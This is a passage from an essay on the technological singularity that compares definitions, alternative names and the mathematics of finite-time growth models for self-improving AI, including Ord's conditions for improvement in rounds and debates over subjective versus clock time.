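Some researchers have returned to the mathematical meaning. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, the AI theorist Marcus Hutter (2012) defines a singularity as "infinite change of an observable quantity in finite time". He distinguishes this from an intelligence explosion, which requires only that intelligence rise rapidly to far beyond the human level. A millionfold increase in a week would be an intelligence explosion, but it would not be a singularity because the increase is finite.

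Hutter expects the laws of physics to prevent a singularity in this strict sense. He still applies the word to finite events, since he allows that turning the whole planet into the best possible computer would be a reasonable approximation to a singularity. If something stopped the process earlier, he would call it a phase transition or something less spectacular.

Ord avoids this difficulty by defining the singularity as a vertical asymptote in a model, the time at which the modelled quantity goes to infinity. This gives an exact date, but nothing has to happen in the world on that date. He remarks that futurists use the word for various pivotal moments, "often with an almost mystical undertone".

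Academic philosophy also has a definition that doesn't involve infinity. David Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* follows earlier scholars and requires a quantity, accelerating growth in that quantity, and a resulting discontinuity in human history. A historian would have to judge whether there was a discontinuity, because a graph can't show whether the change in human history was large and sudden enough.

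In everyday use, "the singularity" often means little more than superhuman AI, or even artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI usually means AI that matches people across the whole range of mental work, so this looser use doesn't require machines to surpass people. The Singularity Institute, a research organization since renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, encouraged the use of the term for superhuman AI by defining the singularity as "the technological creation of smarter-than-human intelligence".

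Altman and Clark recently said that the singularity has begun. Their remarks make sense as claims about capable AI and faster science, but under Hutter's definition, Altman and Clark would need to name a quantity that is heading for infinity.

In *The scary, scary singularity*, a personal newsletter from 2026, McDonald applies another test, which is whether AI research and AI improvement form a feedback loop. He cites an OpenAI model that solved ten major problems in mathematics and computer science, and another that made its own code more efficient and cut server costs by 20%. He concludes that both halves of the loop are possible, but calls the singularity "still theoretical" because, as far as he can tell, AI has not yet sped up the world's economic growth. One newsletter proves little about how people generally use the term. But McDonald and Altman were describing the same year, and they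 could disagree about the singularity even if they agreed about what AI systems could do.

### Proposals for a better name

Writers objected to the word "singularity" almost as soon as it became popular. In 1998, McCluskey suggested replacing it with "the transcendence" or "the transcension" to get rid of the mathematical associations. He thought they encouraged people with apocalyptic tendencies to expect a sudden jump, when an S-shaped rise was more realistic. But Sandberg had used "transcension" for the idea that people will change into something completely different and unknowable. Damien Broderick, in his comment on Vinge, quotes Sandberg's warning that this was "the most dangerous" version because it overwhelms people and ends discussion.

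Broderick, a science fiction writer, preferred "the Spike", after the shape of an exponential curve on a graph of progress. He wanted a name that conveyed acceleration, which "wall" and "curtain" do not. But the name has the same flaw that Kelly found in dates read off exponential curves, and a spike on most graphs is followed by a fall.

Max More, a philosopher and leading Extropian, expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". He argued that even if superhuman AI appeared abruptly, it would need money, experiments and the cooperation of slower people and organizations, so its effects on the world would be continuous rather than a sudden break. Alexander Chislenko, another commentator, proposed the term "Concept Horizon" because a horizon's position depends on the observer.

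In 2004 Brad Templeton, who had published one of Vinge's novels in hypertext, asked his readers to suggest a replacement for the term in *We need a better word than "Singularity"*. He objected to the word because the path through such a change is continuous. Nobody can point to the second when language capable of Shakespeare arose, although people before language could not have understood a poem. He wanted something like "blind corner", a sharp but not impossibly sharp turn that people can't see around.

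One reader suggested "technological phase change", comparing the transition to melting ice, where new rules apply to the water while some of the ice is still solid. This seems the best suggestion for a transition that reaches some industries or countries before others. Another reader proposed "tipping point", which people often identify only in retrospect. A third, Brian Atkins, defended "singularity", arguing that after a hard takeoff people could look back and name the 75.8 hours in which everything changed.

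Tyler proposes returning to Good's term "intelligence explosion". He argues that nobody will look back and give the singularity a date, because human abilities vary widely and machines are already far better than people at some tasks and far worse at others, so they will overtake people gradually. This is a good reason to expect the date to be unclear, but machines could still finish overtaking people by some year, and Vinge had allowed for that in his account of a soft takeoff.

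None of these names displaced the original, and the table gives the main meanings that people now have to tell apart.

| Writer | What the singularity is | Point, period, limit or horizon | What "after" means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good (who did not use the word) | Machines designing ever better machines | A point that starts a process | Machines do the inventing |
| Vinge | The arrival of greater-than-human intelligence | A point or a period, depending on the takeoff, and a horizon | A post-human era that is hard to foresee |
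| Bostrom: verticality | Extremely fast technological development | A point, once someone sets a threshold | Life at the new speed |
| Bostrom: superintelligence | The creation of superhuman AI | A point | A world that contains superhuman AI |
| Bostrom: unpredictability | The end of useful prediction | A horizon | Real events that nobody could foresee |
| Kurzweil | Very rapid, transforming change | A period, dated by a threshold | A higher stretch of the same curve |
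| Modis | The midpoint of an S-shaped curve | A point | Slower change |
| Yudkowsky's own school | Self-improvement that feeds on itself | A short period | Superintelligence near physical limits |
| Hutter | Infinite change in a finite time | A limit | Undefined for the quantity that became infinite |
| Ord | A vertical asymptote in a model | A limit | Nothing in the model, though the world continues |
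| Everyday use | AGI or superhuman AI | A point or a period, depending on the speaker | Life with such AI |

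## When growth reaches infinity at a finite date

Hutter and Ord use "singularity" in a strict sense, to mean a date in a model before which some quantity exceeds every finite level. Whether a model has such a date can be calculated. In most of these models AI helps to improve AI, so the level of capability determines how fast capability rises. Whether there is a singularity then depends on how strong this feedback is and, if the improvements come in separate rounds, on how quickly the rounds get shorter.

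### The power-law equation

Economists who model self-improving AI commonly start from one equation:

dA/dt = kA^r

A is the level of capability and dA/dt is the speed at which it rises. The constant k sets the overall pace, and the exponent r sets the strength of the feedback. Doubling A multiplies the speed by 2^r, so a system twice as capable improves twice as fast if r = 1 and four times as fast if r = 2.

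When r = 1, A grows exponentially as A = A₀e^(kt), where A₀ is the starting level, and stays finite at every date.

In the simplest case with r = 2, A starts at 1 and k = 1, so A grows at the rate A². This is easiest to solve using the reciprocal, 1/A. A small gain in A lowers 1/A by that gain divided by A², so 1/A falls at a constant rate of A²/A² = 1. Since 1/A starts at 1, it equals 1 − t and reaches zero at t = 1. Hence A = 1/(1 − t), the hyperbola with its asymptote at t = 1.

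Every exponent above 1 gives a date. Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, derive a formula for it, which also serves as a latest possible date for any system that improves at least as fast as the equation requires. The formula is easiest to read in terms of the growth rate at the start, g. The wait until infinity is

1 / (g × (r − 1)).

Kendiukhov (2020), in *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, measures AI by processor speed, which doubled every 18 months, a continuous growth rate of about 46% a year. While human engineers do the designing, the exponent r is 1. When AI matches the engineers and takes over, r jumps to 2, and the modeled speed reaches infinity 2.16 years later. Kendiukhov presents these numbers only as an illustration, and the wait is very sensitive to r. With the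 same growth rate at the handover, it would be about 22 years for r = 1.1 and about 216 years for r = 1.01.

So a lot hangs on whether r is above 1, and there are respectable arguments on both sides. Ord explains how recent work derives r from a standard economic model of research. Two effects hold research back. Researchers who work at the same time duplicate each other's efforts, so output rises only as the number of researchers to the power λ, which is at most 1. Ideas also get harder to find, which takes β off the exponent. But if AI does the research, making AI more efficient amounts to hiring more researchers, and with a fixed stock of computers the exponent comes out as

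r = 1 + λ − β.

r exceeds 1 exactly when λ is greater than β. If λ were 0.8 and β 0.5, r would be 1.3 and the model would reach infinity at a finite date. If the values were swapped, r would be 0.7 and growth would be slower than exponential. Ord points out that A in this model measures efficiency, so the amount of AI labour explodes, but not necessarily its intelligence.

Growth can also reach infinity at a finite date when several sources of feedback combine, even if each is too weak on its own. In a message of November 1999, Hanson described the usual approach, in which each factor of production, such as machinery, technology or population, has diminishing returns but all of them together may not. Suppose there are two factors, each with an exponent of 0.6. Doubling one multiplies the rate of growth by about 1.5, and doubling both multiplies it by about 2.3, which is more than double.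 If growth feeds back into both factors, the combined exponent is 1.2 and the model reaches infinity at a finite date.

In a 2007 paper that Sandberg discusses, the economists Hendrik Hakenes and Andreas Irmen rule out such models in advance because they consider infinite knowledge in a finite time impossible. They also reject exponents below 1, which imply that knowledge started from zero at a definite date in the past. Only r = 1, which gives exponential growth, meets both requirements. Sandberg replies that nobody needs to assume a simplified model holds for all time. A model can fit the present well and still fail before the date when it reaches infinity. His reply seems right, since Hakenes and Irmen's requirements would leave exponential growth as the only option whatever the data looked like.

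### Moravec's receding date

Vinge's 1993 essay contained no equations. Hans Moravec supplied some in February 1999, in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*. He let W stand for the world's knowledge and assumed that every addition to it multiplies the speed of computers, V, so that V = e^W. If a constant number of people add to knowledge at a steady pace, then W = t and V = e^t, the familiar exponential improvement. If computers do the work instead, at a rate proportional to their speed, then V = −1/t, where t starts out negative and V becomes infinite at t = 0. Moravec thought it most realistic to add the two kinds of work together, which changed the early part of the curve but still gave it an asymptote.

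He considered V = e^W too optimistic, because new knowledge often replaces old knowledge instead of multiplying its effect. He tried weaker assumptions and was surprised by how hard it was to eliminate the asymptote. There was still one when V was only e^√W. V = W gave exponential growth with no asymptote, but V = W² produced one again. He had expected no asymptote between V = W and V = W², but he could not solve the equations in that range.

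Hanson was commenting on this work in his message that November. He argued that anyone can write down equations, with or without singularities, and that the best guide to choosing among them is how well they explain the economic growth of the last few thousand years.

Moravec went on to discuss exponents between 1 and 2 with Kurzweil and Vinge. In October 2003 he posted a replacement for the earlier note. Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, writes the exponent as (n + 1)/n, so that n = 1 means an exponent of 2 and a large n means an exponent just above 1. The equation that had defeated him then has a short solution. If x starts at 1,

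x = (n/(n − t))^n,

which becomes infinite at t = n.

| Exponent | Date of infinity | x at t = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | no value |
| 1.5 | 2 | 4 |
| 1.1 | 10 | 2.868 |
| 1.01 | 100 | 2.732 |
| 1.001 | 1,000 | 2.720 |
| 1 | none | 2.718 |

As the exponent falls towards 1, the date moves later without limit. At exactly 1 the solution becomes e^t, and in Moravec's words the singularity "vanishes to infinitely far into the future". The claim that the singularity is infinitely far away therefore has a precise meaning, and within this family it is true only of exponential growth, not of any faster growth.

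One unit of time in the table is the time the quantity would take to grow 2.718-fold at its initial rate. If the quantity initially grows at 3% a year, one unit is about 33 years, so an exponent of 1.01 would put the date when it reaches infinity about 3,300 years away.

The right-hand column shows why it would be hard to tell which row applied. At t = 1 the curve with the exponent 1.01 is only half a per cent above the exponential, which is less than the error in any realistic measurement of technological progress. By t = 90 the first curve has reached 10^100 and the exponential about 10^39.

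### A test for any growth rule

There is no particular reason why feedback should follow a power of A. The general equation is dA/dt = f(A), where f can be any rule that turns a level into a speed. The time needed to climb a small step is the height of the step divided by the speed at that level, so the time needed to climb all the way up is the sum of these small times:

T = ∫ dA/f(A), taken from the starting level to infinity.

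A becomes infinite at time T if this integral is finite, and never does if the integral is infinite. Ichida (2026), in *Criteria for memory-induced blow-up in distributed delay differential equations*, gives the exact statement, called an Osgood-type condition. The condition requires f to be positive at the starting level and every level above it. For example, suppose a system improves at a rate of A² but loses A to upkeep, so that f(A) = A² − A. It reaches infinity at t = 0.69 if it starts at A = 2, but shrinks if it starts at A = 0.5, because upkeep then exceeds improvement.

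For f(A) = A² and a start at 1, the integral is 1, which is the date when the hyperbola reaches infinity. For f(A) = A, the integral is infinite. The best-known case between these two is f(A) = A log A, with natural logarithms, which Kurzweil preferred. Ord gives a reason why AI research might follow this rule. If A is the number of AI researchers, and each one's output rises with the logarithm of A because they learn a little from one another, then their combined output follows A log A.

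Under this rule, A grows as A₀^(e^t), a double exponential. This is faster than any exponential, and the doubling time shrinks towards zero. Starting from A₀ = 2, the first doubling takes 0.69 units of time, the second 0.41, the third 0.29 and the fourth 0.22. But the doubling times do not shrink fast enough for A to reach infinity at a finite date. A thousand doublings take 6.9 units and a million take 13.8, and the total time keeps growing without limit.

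Moravec found that the rule x(1 + log x) gives a double exponential with no asymptote, while the slightly stronger rule x(1 + log x)² reaches infinity at t = 1. In a step he called "Tickling the tail of the singularity", he replaced the square with a factor of the logarithm of the logarithm, then added a factor with another nested logarithm. This gave triple and quadruple exponentials that were finite at every date. He wondered what lay at the end of this sequence. Kendiukhov observes, with regret, that no single function marks the boundary between rules that reach infinity at a finite date and rules that don't.

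Two quick checks are usually enough to tell whether growth reaches infinity at a finite date. According to *Numerical integration of blow-up problems on the basis of non-local transformations* (2017), this can happen only if f(A)/A grows without limit, and it must happen if f(A) grows like A raised to a power greater than 1. Only rules that pass the first check and fail the second need the full integral. The gap between the checks is narrow, but anyone who starts from the power-law equation assumes that no rules fall within it, so every super-exponential curve has an asymptote because of the formula chosen.

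A quantity's growth rate can also become infinite while the quantity itself stays finite. Ichida's example is du/dt = 1/(1 − u). Starting from zero, u reaches 1 at t = 0.5, and its growth rate becomes infinite as it approaches 1. Jafari and colleagues count this as a second type of finite-time singularity, so under their definition capability can have a singularity at a finite level.

### Felten's case against a literal singularity

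In his first post on the CITP blog, Felten correctly noted that even "ordinary" super-exponential growth does not produce a literal singularity, as the A log A case shows. Exponential progress is slower still, so it does not produce one either.

In a second post on the Princeton CITP blog, in January 2018, Felten argued that exponential progress would not be an explosion either, and that machine intelligence might not even progress exponentially. His evidence came from chess, where computer speed and the efficiency of algorithms both grew exponentially over more than thirty years, but the Elo ratings of chess programs rose in a straight line. A player rated 100 Elo points above another should win 64% of the time. If designing machines is like playing chess, the speed of improvement would be proportional to the logarithm of intelligence. Intelligence would then grow roughly like t log t, from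 about 460 at t = 100 to about 1,060 at t = 200. This is barely faster than a straight line, and the integral test shows that it does not reach infinity at any finite date.

The chess evidence is weaker than it looks because, as Ord notes, an Elo rating is itself the logarithm of a more basic measure, the odds of winning. A lead of 100 points means odds of about 1.8 to 1, and a lead of 1,000 points means odds of about 316 to 1. Linear growth in Elo is therefore exponential growth in odds, and it is not obvious which scale is the natural one for the ability to design machines. The choice of scale affects whether progress looks exponential or linear, but not whether it reaches infinity on some date, because if a quantity passes every finite level by then, so does its logarithm.

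The economic models with r above 1 provide the theoretical basis that Felten said he did not know of, and Moravec had published his equations years earlier. But nobody has shown that the feedback in AI research is strong enough to meet the test at all levels, and Felten could fairly put the burden of proof on those who believe it is.

### Improvement in rounds

In a differential equation, every gain feeds back at once. But an AI system can't help build its successors until its own design and training are finished. In his August 2026 paper, Ord therefore models improvement as a series of rounds. Each round raises capability by some amount and takes some amount of clock time, called its generation time.

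Growth that happens in rounds of fixed length does not reach infinity at a finite date. Suppose each round takes one unit of time and adds A² to A, the same rule that gave the hyperbola. Starting from 1, the levels are 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. Each level is finite, and only finitely many rounds happen before any given date. At t = 1, when the hyperbola is infinite, this process has reached 2. Making the rounds ten times shorter, with each adding a tenth of A², raises the level at t = 1 to only 6.1. The hyperbola reaches infinity because its gains compound infinitely often in a finite time.

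Rounds that keep getting shorter can do it, and Ord gives the exact condition. Capability reaches infinity at a finite date if and only if

- the generation times add up to a finite total, and
- the gains add up to infinity.

He calls the first the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher's puzzles about completing infinitely many steps, and the second the boundlessness condition.

If the generation times add up to infinity, only finitely many rounds can finish before any given date. Each round adds a finite amount, so capability is still finite on that date. If the gains add up to a finite total, capability can never exceed the starting level plus that total, even after infinitely many rounds. Capability can therefore reach infinity at a finite date only if the generation times have a finite sum and the gains have an infinite one.

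These conditions are also sufficient. Since the gains add up to infinity, capability passes any given level after a finite number of rounds. Since infinitely many rounds fit into a finite total time, those rounds finish before that time is up. Capability therefore passes every level before the date when the total time ends, which is what a finite-time singularity means.

Extra strength on one condition can't make up for failing the other. Ord shows this with two processes.

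In the first, the nth round takes 1/n of a unit of time and multiplies capability by 2^A. Starting from 1, capability goes to 2, 8 and 2,048, and the fourth round takes it to a number with 620 digits. These four rounds take about 2.1 units of time. But the times 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on have no finite total, because the third and fourth add up to more than a half, as do the next four, the eight after those, and so on. It takes 12,367 rounds to use up 10 units of time. On any date, the process has completed only a finite number of rounds, so capability never reaches infinity.

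In the second process, the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 of a unit and adds 1/n to capability. The gains shrink, but by the argument just given they add up to infinity. The slightly larger exponent makes the times add up to a finite total, so the process has a singularity after about 100.6 units.

Ord concludes that a tiny difference in how fast the rounds shorten outweighs a vast difference in what each round achieves. This is true of whether a process reaches infinity, but it doesn't make the second process more powerful. A thousandth of a time unit before its singularity, after some 10^500 rounds, the second process has added only about 1,150 to its starting level. The first process was vastly beyond that after four rounds. The date at which a model reaches infinity is therefore a very poor guide to how capable the machines are at any time before it.

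Moravec had come close to the same condition. According to Ord, Moravec noticed that if each generation of machines builds the next, making the nth generation n times as fast as the first is not enough, while making it n² times as fast is. These speeds correspond to generation times of 1/n and 1/n². The well-known argument in which each round takes half as long as the last also easily meets the Zeno condition.

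### If a round can only get so short

If every round must take at least some minimum time, infinitely many rounds take infinite time, so growth cannot reach infinity at a finite date, however large the gains. Ten years allows at most about 3,650 rounds if the minimum is one day, and about 300 billion if it is a thousandth of a second, which is still a finite number.

Ord thinks such a minimum is very likely. The feedback loops that could improve AI differ greatly in length. Developing a successor to the most advanced machines for printing chips takes decades, and improving the first stage of a model's training takes months. Rewriting the software that surrounds a model may take seconds, but Ord expects the shortest loops to run out of improvements quickly if the rest of the system stays the same.

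Progress would still be extremely fast by human standards. If each round increases capability by the same percentage and the rounds eventually reach a minimum length, growth becomes exponential. With a gain of 10% per round and one round a day, capability would rise about 10^15-fold in a year. While the rounds were still getting shorter, growth would be faster than exponential. Ord regards super-exponential growth without an asymptote as the default for self-improving AI, although it is a narrow exception among differential equations.

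The argument needs a minimum delay, and a long average delay is not enough. If the speed of improvement depends only on the level reached a fixed time earlier, capability can't become infinite, for the same reason as with rounds. Ichida studies a different kind of delay, in which the speed depends on a weighted sum of all past levels, with recent ones counting most. If the speed is this sum raised to a power above 1, capability reaches infinity at a finite date. This can happen even when the average delay is a year, because a little of the feedback comes from the immediate past.

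AI research consists of many overlapping loops, so Ichida's equation arguably describes it better than a series of separate rounds does. But the shortest loops would have to keep contributing at every level of capability, which Ord doubts. Real feedback also takes time, because it has to pass through some physical process, such as a signal in a chip. The case for a minimum loop time is therefore strong, though that minimum could be far shorter than people would notice.

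### Why rising growth rates are not enough

Sornette and Cauwels (2014), in *Financial bubbles*, use a rising growth rate to diagnose unsustainable prices, though people who see growth rates rise are tempted to infer that a singularity is coming. In the paper's example, a population of 2 grows at 2% a year, and the growth rate doubles each time the population doubles. The first doubling takes 34.65 years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, so the population becomes infinite after 69.3 years.

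The result depends on what makes the growth rate rise. Suppose instead that the rate doubles every 34.65 years, regardless of the population's size. This second population also grows at 2%, then 4%, then 8%, and differs from the first only in when the rate rises. The two are identical for the first 34.65 years. After 69.3 years, when the first is infinite, the second is 16. The second reaches 256 about 35 years later and remains finite on every date after that.

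Ord's example is a measure of intelligence that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If the growth rate kept rising by ten percentage points a month, the measure would increase about 310-fold in the first year and roughly 81-million-fold in two years. It would never become infinite, because any date is a finite number of months away and the growth in each month is finite.

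Shrinking doubling times can mislead in the same way. Suppose each round takes a year in the process that goes 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. The process never reaches infinity at a finite date, because only a finite number of rounds fit into any finite time. Yet its average doubling time is 365 days in the first year, 230 in the second, 130 in the third, 67 in the fourth and 34 in the fifth. An observer who saw the figure roughly halve each time might add up the future halves and wrongly predict a singularity within weeks. The sum is too short because it counts each figure once, while each is an average over a whole year, and the fifth year alone contains almost eleven doublings.

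Jafari and colleagues propose a more careful measurement. They would estimate the exponent itself by checking how much faster a system improves when its capability is 1% higher. A value above 1 over a long period would count as evidence for a coming singularity, though not as proof. For the rule A log A, the measured exponent is 1.43 at A = 10 and 1.07 at A = 1,000,000. It stays above 1 throughout, but growth under this rule never reaches infinity at a finite date. The exponent for Moravec's x(1 + log x)² also falls towards 1, yet growth under that rule does reach infinity at a finite date. A finite date would be guaranteed if the exponent stayed above 1 by some fixed margin however high capability rose.

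Measurements can only cover a finite range of A. A system could improve at the rate A² until A reaches a million, and at a million times A from then on. It would follow the hyperbola exactly until t = 0.999999, then grow exponentially and never become infinite. Ord concludes more generally that returns over a finite range can neither confirm nor rule out a singularity unless one assumes a particular formula for the rest of the curve.

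In a model with random fluctuations, even someone who knew the correct equation could not predict when growth would reach infinity. Kendiukhov added such fluctuations to his equation with r = 2 and simulated it many times. Without them, the model reached infinity after 25 periods. With them, it took anywhere from about 25 to 200 periods, and some runs had not reached infinity when the simulation ended at 200. Larger fluctuations also made the hyperbolic curve look like an exponential.

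Generation times are easier to observe than the shape of a growth curve at levels nobody has reached. Ord suggests that governments could require the leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for the main stages of training. If those times stopped falling, it would be a sign that growth was becoming exponential.

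## The argument that infinitely fast learning puts the singularity infinitely far away

A model of self-improving AI can reach infinity on a definite calendar date. One can still argue that nobody would ever arrive there, because infinitely much would have to happen first. The singularity in this argument is a finite-time singularity in the speed of learning, and the reasoning has four steps:

1. At the singularity, learning is infinitely fast.
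2. The distance to an event should be counted in the learning or thinking that comes before it, and not in calendar years.
3. Infinitely much learning therefore lies between now and the singularity.
4. So nobody ever arrives, and there is no "after".

No well-known writer seems to have defended all four steps together, though several have held one or two of them. Lorrey came closest to the conclusion in September 1998, when he claimed that nobody will ever reach the singularity. But he based this claim on his receding horizon, which would also recede if progress were slow and steady, and he never mentions infinite learning. In February 1998, he had written that people were already in the singularity, which he called "an era that never ends" and in which change only gets steeper. People can't already be in something that nobody will ever reach, so he must have used the word for two different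 things.

The best support for counting in thoughts comes from the theory of computation. *Infinite Time Turing Machines* extends the standard mathematical model of a computer to calculations with infinitely many steps. An infinitely fast computer would complete such a calculation in a finite time. The paper suggests that it may be more natural to think of the calculation as infinitely long, because the step is the logical unit of computation. This is close to steps 2 and 3, but the paper doesn't conclude that the calculation never ends. It studies what a machine could compute if it completed all the steps.

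### The speed-doubling case

The standard example comes from a 1996 essay by Yudkowsky, which David Chalmers (2010) quotes in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis*: "Computing speed doubles every two subjective years of work." Suppose AI systems reach human level and take over the design of computers. Their first doubling takes two years. They then think twice as fast, so the next two subjective years take one year by the clock, the two after that take six months, and so on. Each doubling takes half the time remaining until the four-year mark, so the total approaches four years but never exceeds it.

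| Doublings so far | Subjective years passed | Clock time left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4 years |
| 1 | 2 | 2 years |
| 5 | 10 | 46 days |
| 10 | 20 | 34 hours |
| 20 | 40 | 2 minutes |
| 30 | 60 | 0.12 seconds |
| 50 | 100 | 0.11 microseconds |

Subjective time has no end, because every doubling adds another two years. After a subjective century of work, the designers still have infinitely many years ahead of them, as they did on the first day. *Physical Time and Human Time* (2022) makes the same point about the universe, which is 13.8 billion years old. At twice that age it will be no closer to being infinitely old, since an infinite time will still remain. Measured in subjective time, the singularity is never near, which is the opposite of Kelly's complaint that it is always near.

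The total would still be finite with somewhat different numbers. If speed rose smoothly instead of jumping every two subjective years, it would follow a hyperbola and become infinite after about 2.9 years. If every two subjective years raised speed by only 10%, it would become infinite after 22 years. These results assume that speedups don't get harder. If each doubling took twice as much subjective work as the one before, each would take two calendar years, and speed would grow exponentially without ever becoming infinite.

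The underlying idea is older than computers. *Physics and metaphysics looks at computation* traces it to the mathematician Hermann Weyl, who imagined a machine that gives its first result after half a minute, the second a quarter of a minute later, the third an eighth of a minute after that, and so on. According to the paper, the intrinsic time of such a computation goes to infinity, while the time of an outside observer stays finite.

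Chalmers considers growth in intelligence as well as speed. He supposes that each machine needs two subjective years to produce a successor that is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent. Infinitely many generations then fit into four years, and both speed and intelligence pass every finite level, but speed grows much faster. With 0.12 seconds left, the machines would be a billion times faster than at the start but only about 17 times as intelligent, on whatever scale makes "10% more intelligent" meaningful. Almost all of the growth in intelligence would therefore happen in those last 0.12 seconds.

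Chalmers credits the argument to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff, but Solomonoff's version is different. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Solomonoff (1985) assumed that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every four years as long as the community of computer scientists stays the same size. Once machines can do computer scientists' work, money can add machine researchers to the community, which makes computing power cheaper still. By his figures, if yearly spending is a tenth of what it would cost to match the human community at the starting price, the community becomes infinitely large after about 11 years. With a tenth of that spending, it takes between 21 and 22 years.

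Solomonoff's example shows that the distance to the singularity in subjective time depends on whose time is counted. Near the date when his equations reach infinity, each halving of the remaining time adds about eight years' worth of work by a community of the original size, so the community's total work is infinite. But he describes the growth as coming from building duplicate machines. If they all think at the same speed, no single machine experiences more than the 11 years.

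Neither Solomonoff nor Yudkowsky concluded that nobody would reach the singularity. Solomonoff wrote that infinities like his usually mean that the equations are ceasing to hold. He called infinity "a bit high" but thought a hundredfold increase very likely within those 11 years, and his equation reaches that level about six weeks before the date when it becomes infinite. In *Sites: Staring Into The Singularity & Algernon's Law* (1996), which announced his essay to the Extropians, Yudkowsky said that discussing life after the singularity was futile, but the essay's theme was that beings smarter than humans are incomprehensible. He also gave his readers an interim meaning of life, "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!", which suggests that he thought it could be reached. According to Chalmers, Yudkowsky later marked the essay obsolete and stopped endorsing both its argument from hardware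 trends and its forecast of a singularity by 2021.

### Infinite speed with a finite total

The speed-doubling case does contain an infinite amount of subjective time. But the general argument is false, because infinitely fast learning does not always add up to an infinite amount of learning, as we saw with the square root of x. The table compares two learners that both reach infinite speed at t = 1. The total learned stays finite in one case, as it does for the square root, and becomes infinite in the other.

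| t | Speed 1/(2√(1 − t)) | Total learned | Speed 1/(1 − t) | Total learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 5 | 0.9 | 100 | 4.6 |
| 0.9999 | 50 | 0.99 | 10,000 | 9.2 |
| 0.999999 | 500 | 0.999 | 1,000,000 | 13.8 |
| 1 | no value | 1 | no value | no finite total |

The first learner's speed grows without limit, yet by t = 1 it has learned exactly 1 unit, the same as a learner with a constant speed of 1. The second learner's total does grow without limit, though slowly. If the speed is 1/(1 − t) raised to some power, the total is infinite when that power is 1 or more and finite when it is less. The test is therefore whether the accumulated total diverges, which can't be determined from the speed at the last moment. In the version with separate rounds, Ord likewise requires the gains to add up to infinity.

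Infinite thinking time also does not guarantee infinite learning. If each subjective year taught half as much as the one before, an endless series of them would teach only twice as much as the first. Hutter also points out that a mind which speeds up while its surroundings do not becomes "deprived of information". It has more time to reflect on each observation but gets fewer observations per subjective year. After twenty doublings, an experiment that takes a day by the clock would take about 2,900 subjective years. Only four years' worth of such experiments fit in before the date, however long the insiders spend interpreting them. They could go on proving theorems, which needs no experiments, but what they could learn about the physical world might well be limited.

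The choice of scale can also make a finite improvement look infinite. In Hutter's example, a chess program's intelligence runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is perfect play, and rises steadily so that it equals t at time t. On the scale 1/(1 − intelligence), the same program's score goes to infinity at t = 1, although its play is no different. Hutter finds the original scale more plausible, because a program at 0.501 is only a tiny bit better than one at 0.5. He adds that in a richer world than chess the natural scale may have no upper limit. A claim that infinitely much learning lies ahead therefore needs a measure of learning, and a reason to prefer it to one that gives a finite total.

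### Insiders and outsiders

How far away the singularity is depends on the type of growth and, in one case, on who is asking.

Under exponential growth, the singularity is "infinitely far away" only in the sense that it never happens, on any clock. Under a hyperbolic speed-up, it has a date, which is a finite time away for observers outside the speed-up but infinitely far away for those inside it.

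Hutter coined the terms "insider" and "outsider" for this situation. His insiders live as software in a virtual world. If extra computing power speeds up the insiders and their world uniformly, they can't tell that anything has happened unless they have a window to the outside, where everything would seem to slow down. If the speed-up is hyperbolic, their endless future fits into a finite stretch of clock time, and through the window they would see the outside universe slow down and "ultimately come to a halt".

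*Subjective Relativity, Time Dilation and Divergence*, a post by Jacob Cannell on the forum LessWrong, calculates that at a millionfold speed-up, a subjective year would pass every thirty seconds. Watching five minutes of somebody's walk to work would take a subjective decade. In Yudkowsky's example, the insiders reach this speed after 40 subjective years. A calendar outside their window would get closer and closer to the fourth anniversary but never reach it.

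The outsiders would reach the fourth anniversary on schedule, but it is less clear what they would see before then. Hutter first considers a fixed amount of matter that turns into ever more efficient computers. For a while, outsiders could record what happens inside and study it in slow motion, though they would fall further behind. Eventually their recorders would be too slow. They could still measure some crude statistical properties, but he doubts that they would connect these with intelligence, partly because the insiders would want to compress their data to save memory, and perfectly compressed data looks exactly like random noise. If the computers instead spread outwards and took over more and more matter, the outsiders would have to flee and would eventually fail to escape.

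Hutter concludes that an intelligence explosion might take place without anyone observing it. Hanson partly disagrees in *Hutter on Singularity*, noting that foragers outside farming societies and farmers outside industrial cities also watched faster change from a distance. They found the change harder to follow the faster it got, but they met no sharp boundary at which understanding became impossible. The people in these examples all thought at the same speed, so the examples may not apply to a millionfold difference in speed. They do make a gradual loss of understanding more likely than a sudden one, and in either case an outsider who understood nothing could still tell the date.

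Hutter notes that an astronaut falling into a black hole has a short wait while a distant observer waits forever, whereas in a speed-up the participants wait forever. The analogy therefore does not support the claim that nobody reaches the singularity, because in each case the date arrives by somebody's clock.

*Zeno meets modern science* describes another example from relativity that fits better. A Master sends a Servant off to test Goldbach's conjecture, the claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. The Servant checks one number after another for an infinite time by its own clock. In some solutions of Einstein's equations, this whole search lies in the past of a single point on the Master's path, which the Master reaches after a finite time. If the Master has received no counterexample by then, the conjecture is true. Nobody knows whether such a spacetime is physically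 possible. But the example is consistent, and it shows that infinitely many steps can come before a moment that someone lives past, even though the Servant could never reach that moment by counting.

### Which clock measures the distance

A defender of the argument could reply that the insiders' clock is the right one and that the calendar is arbitrary because it depends on how fast the Earth turns. Cosmologists have had a similar dispute about the past.

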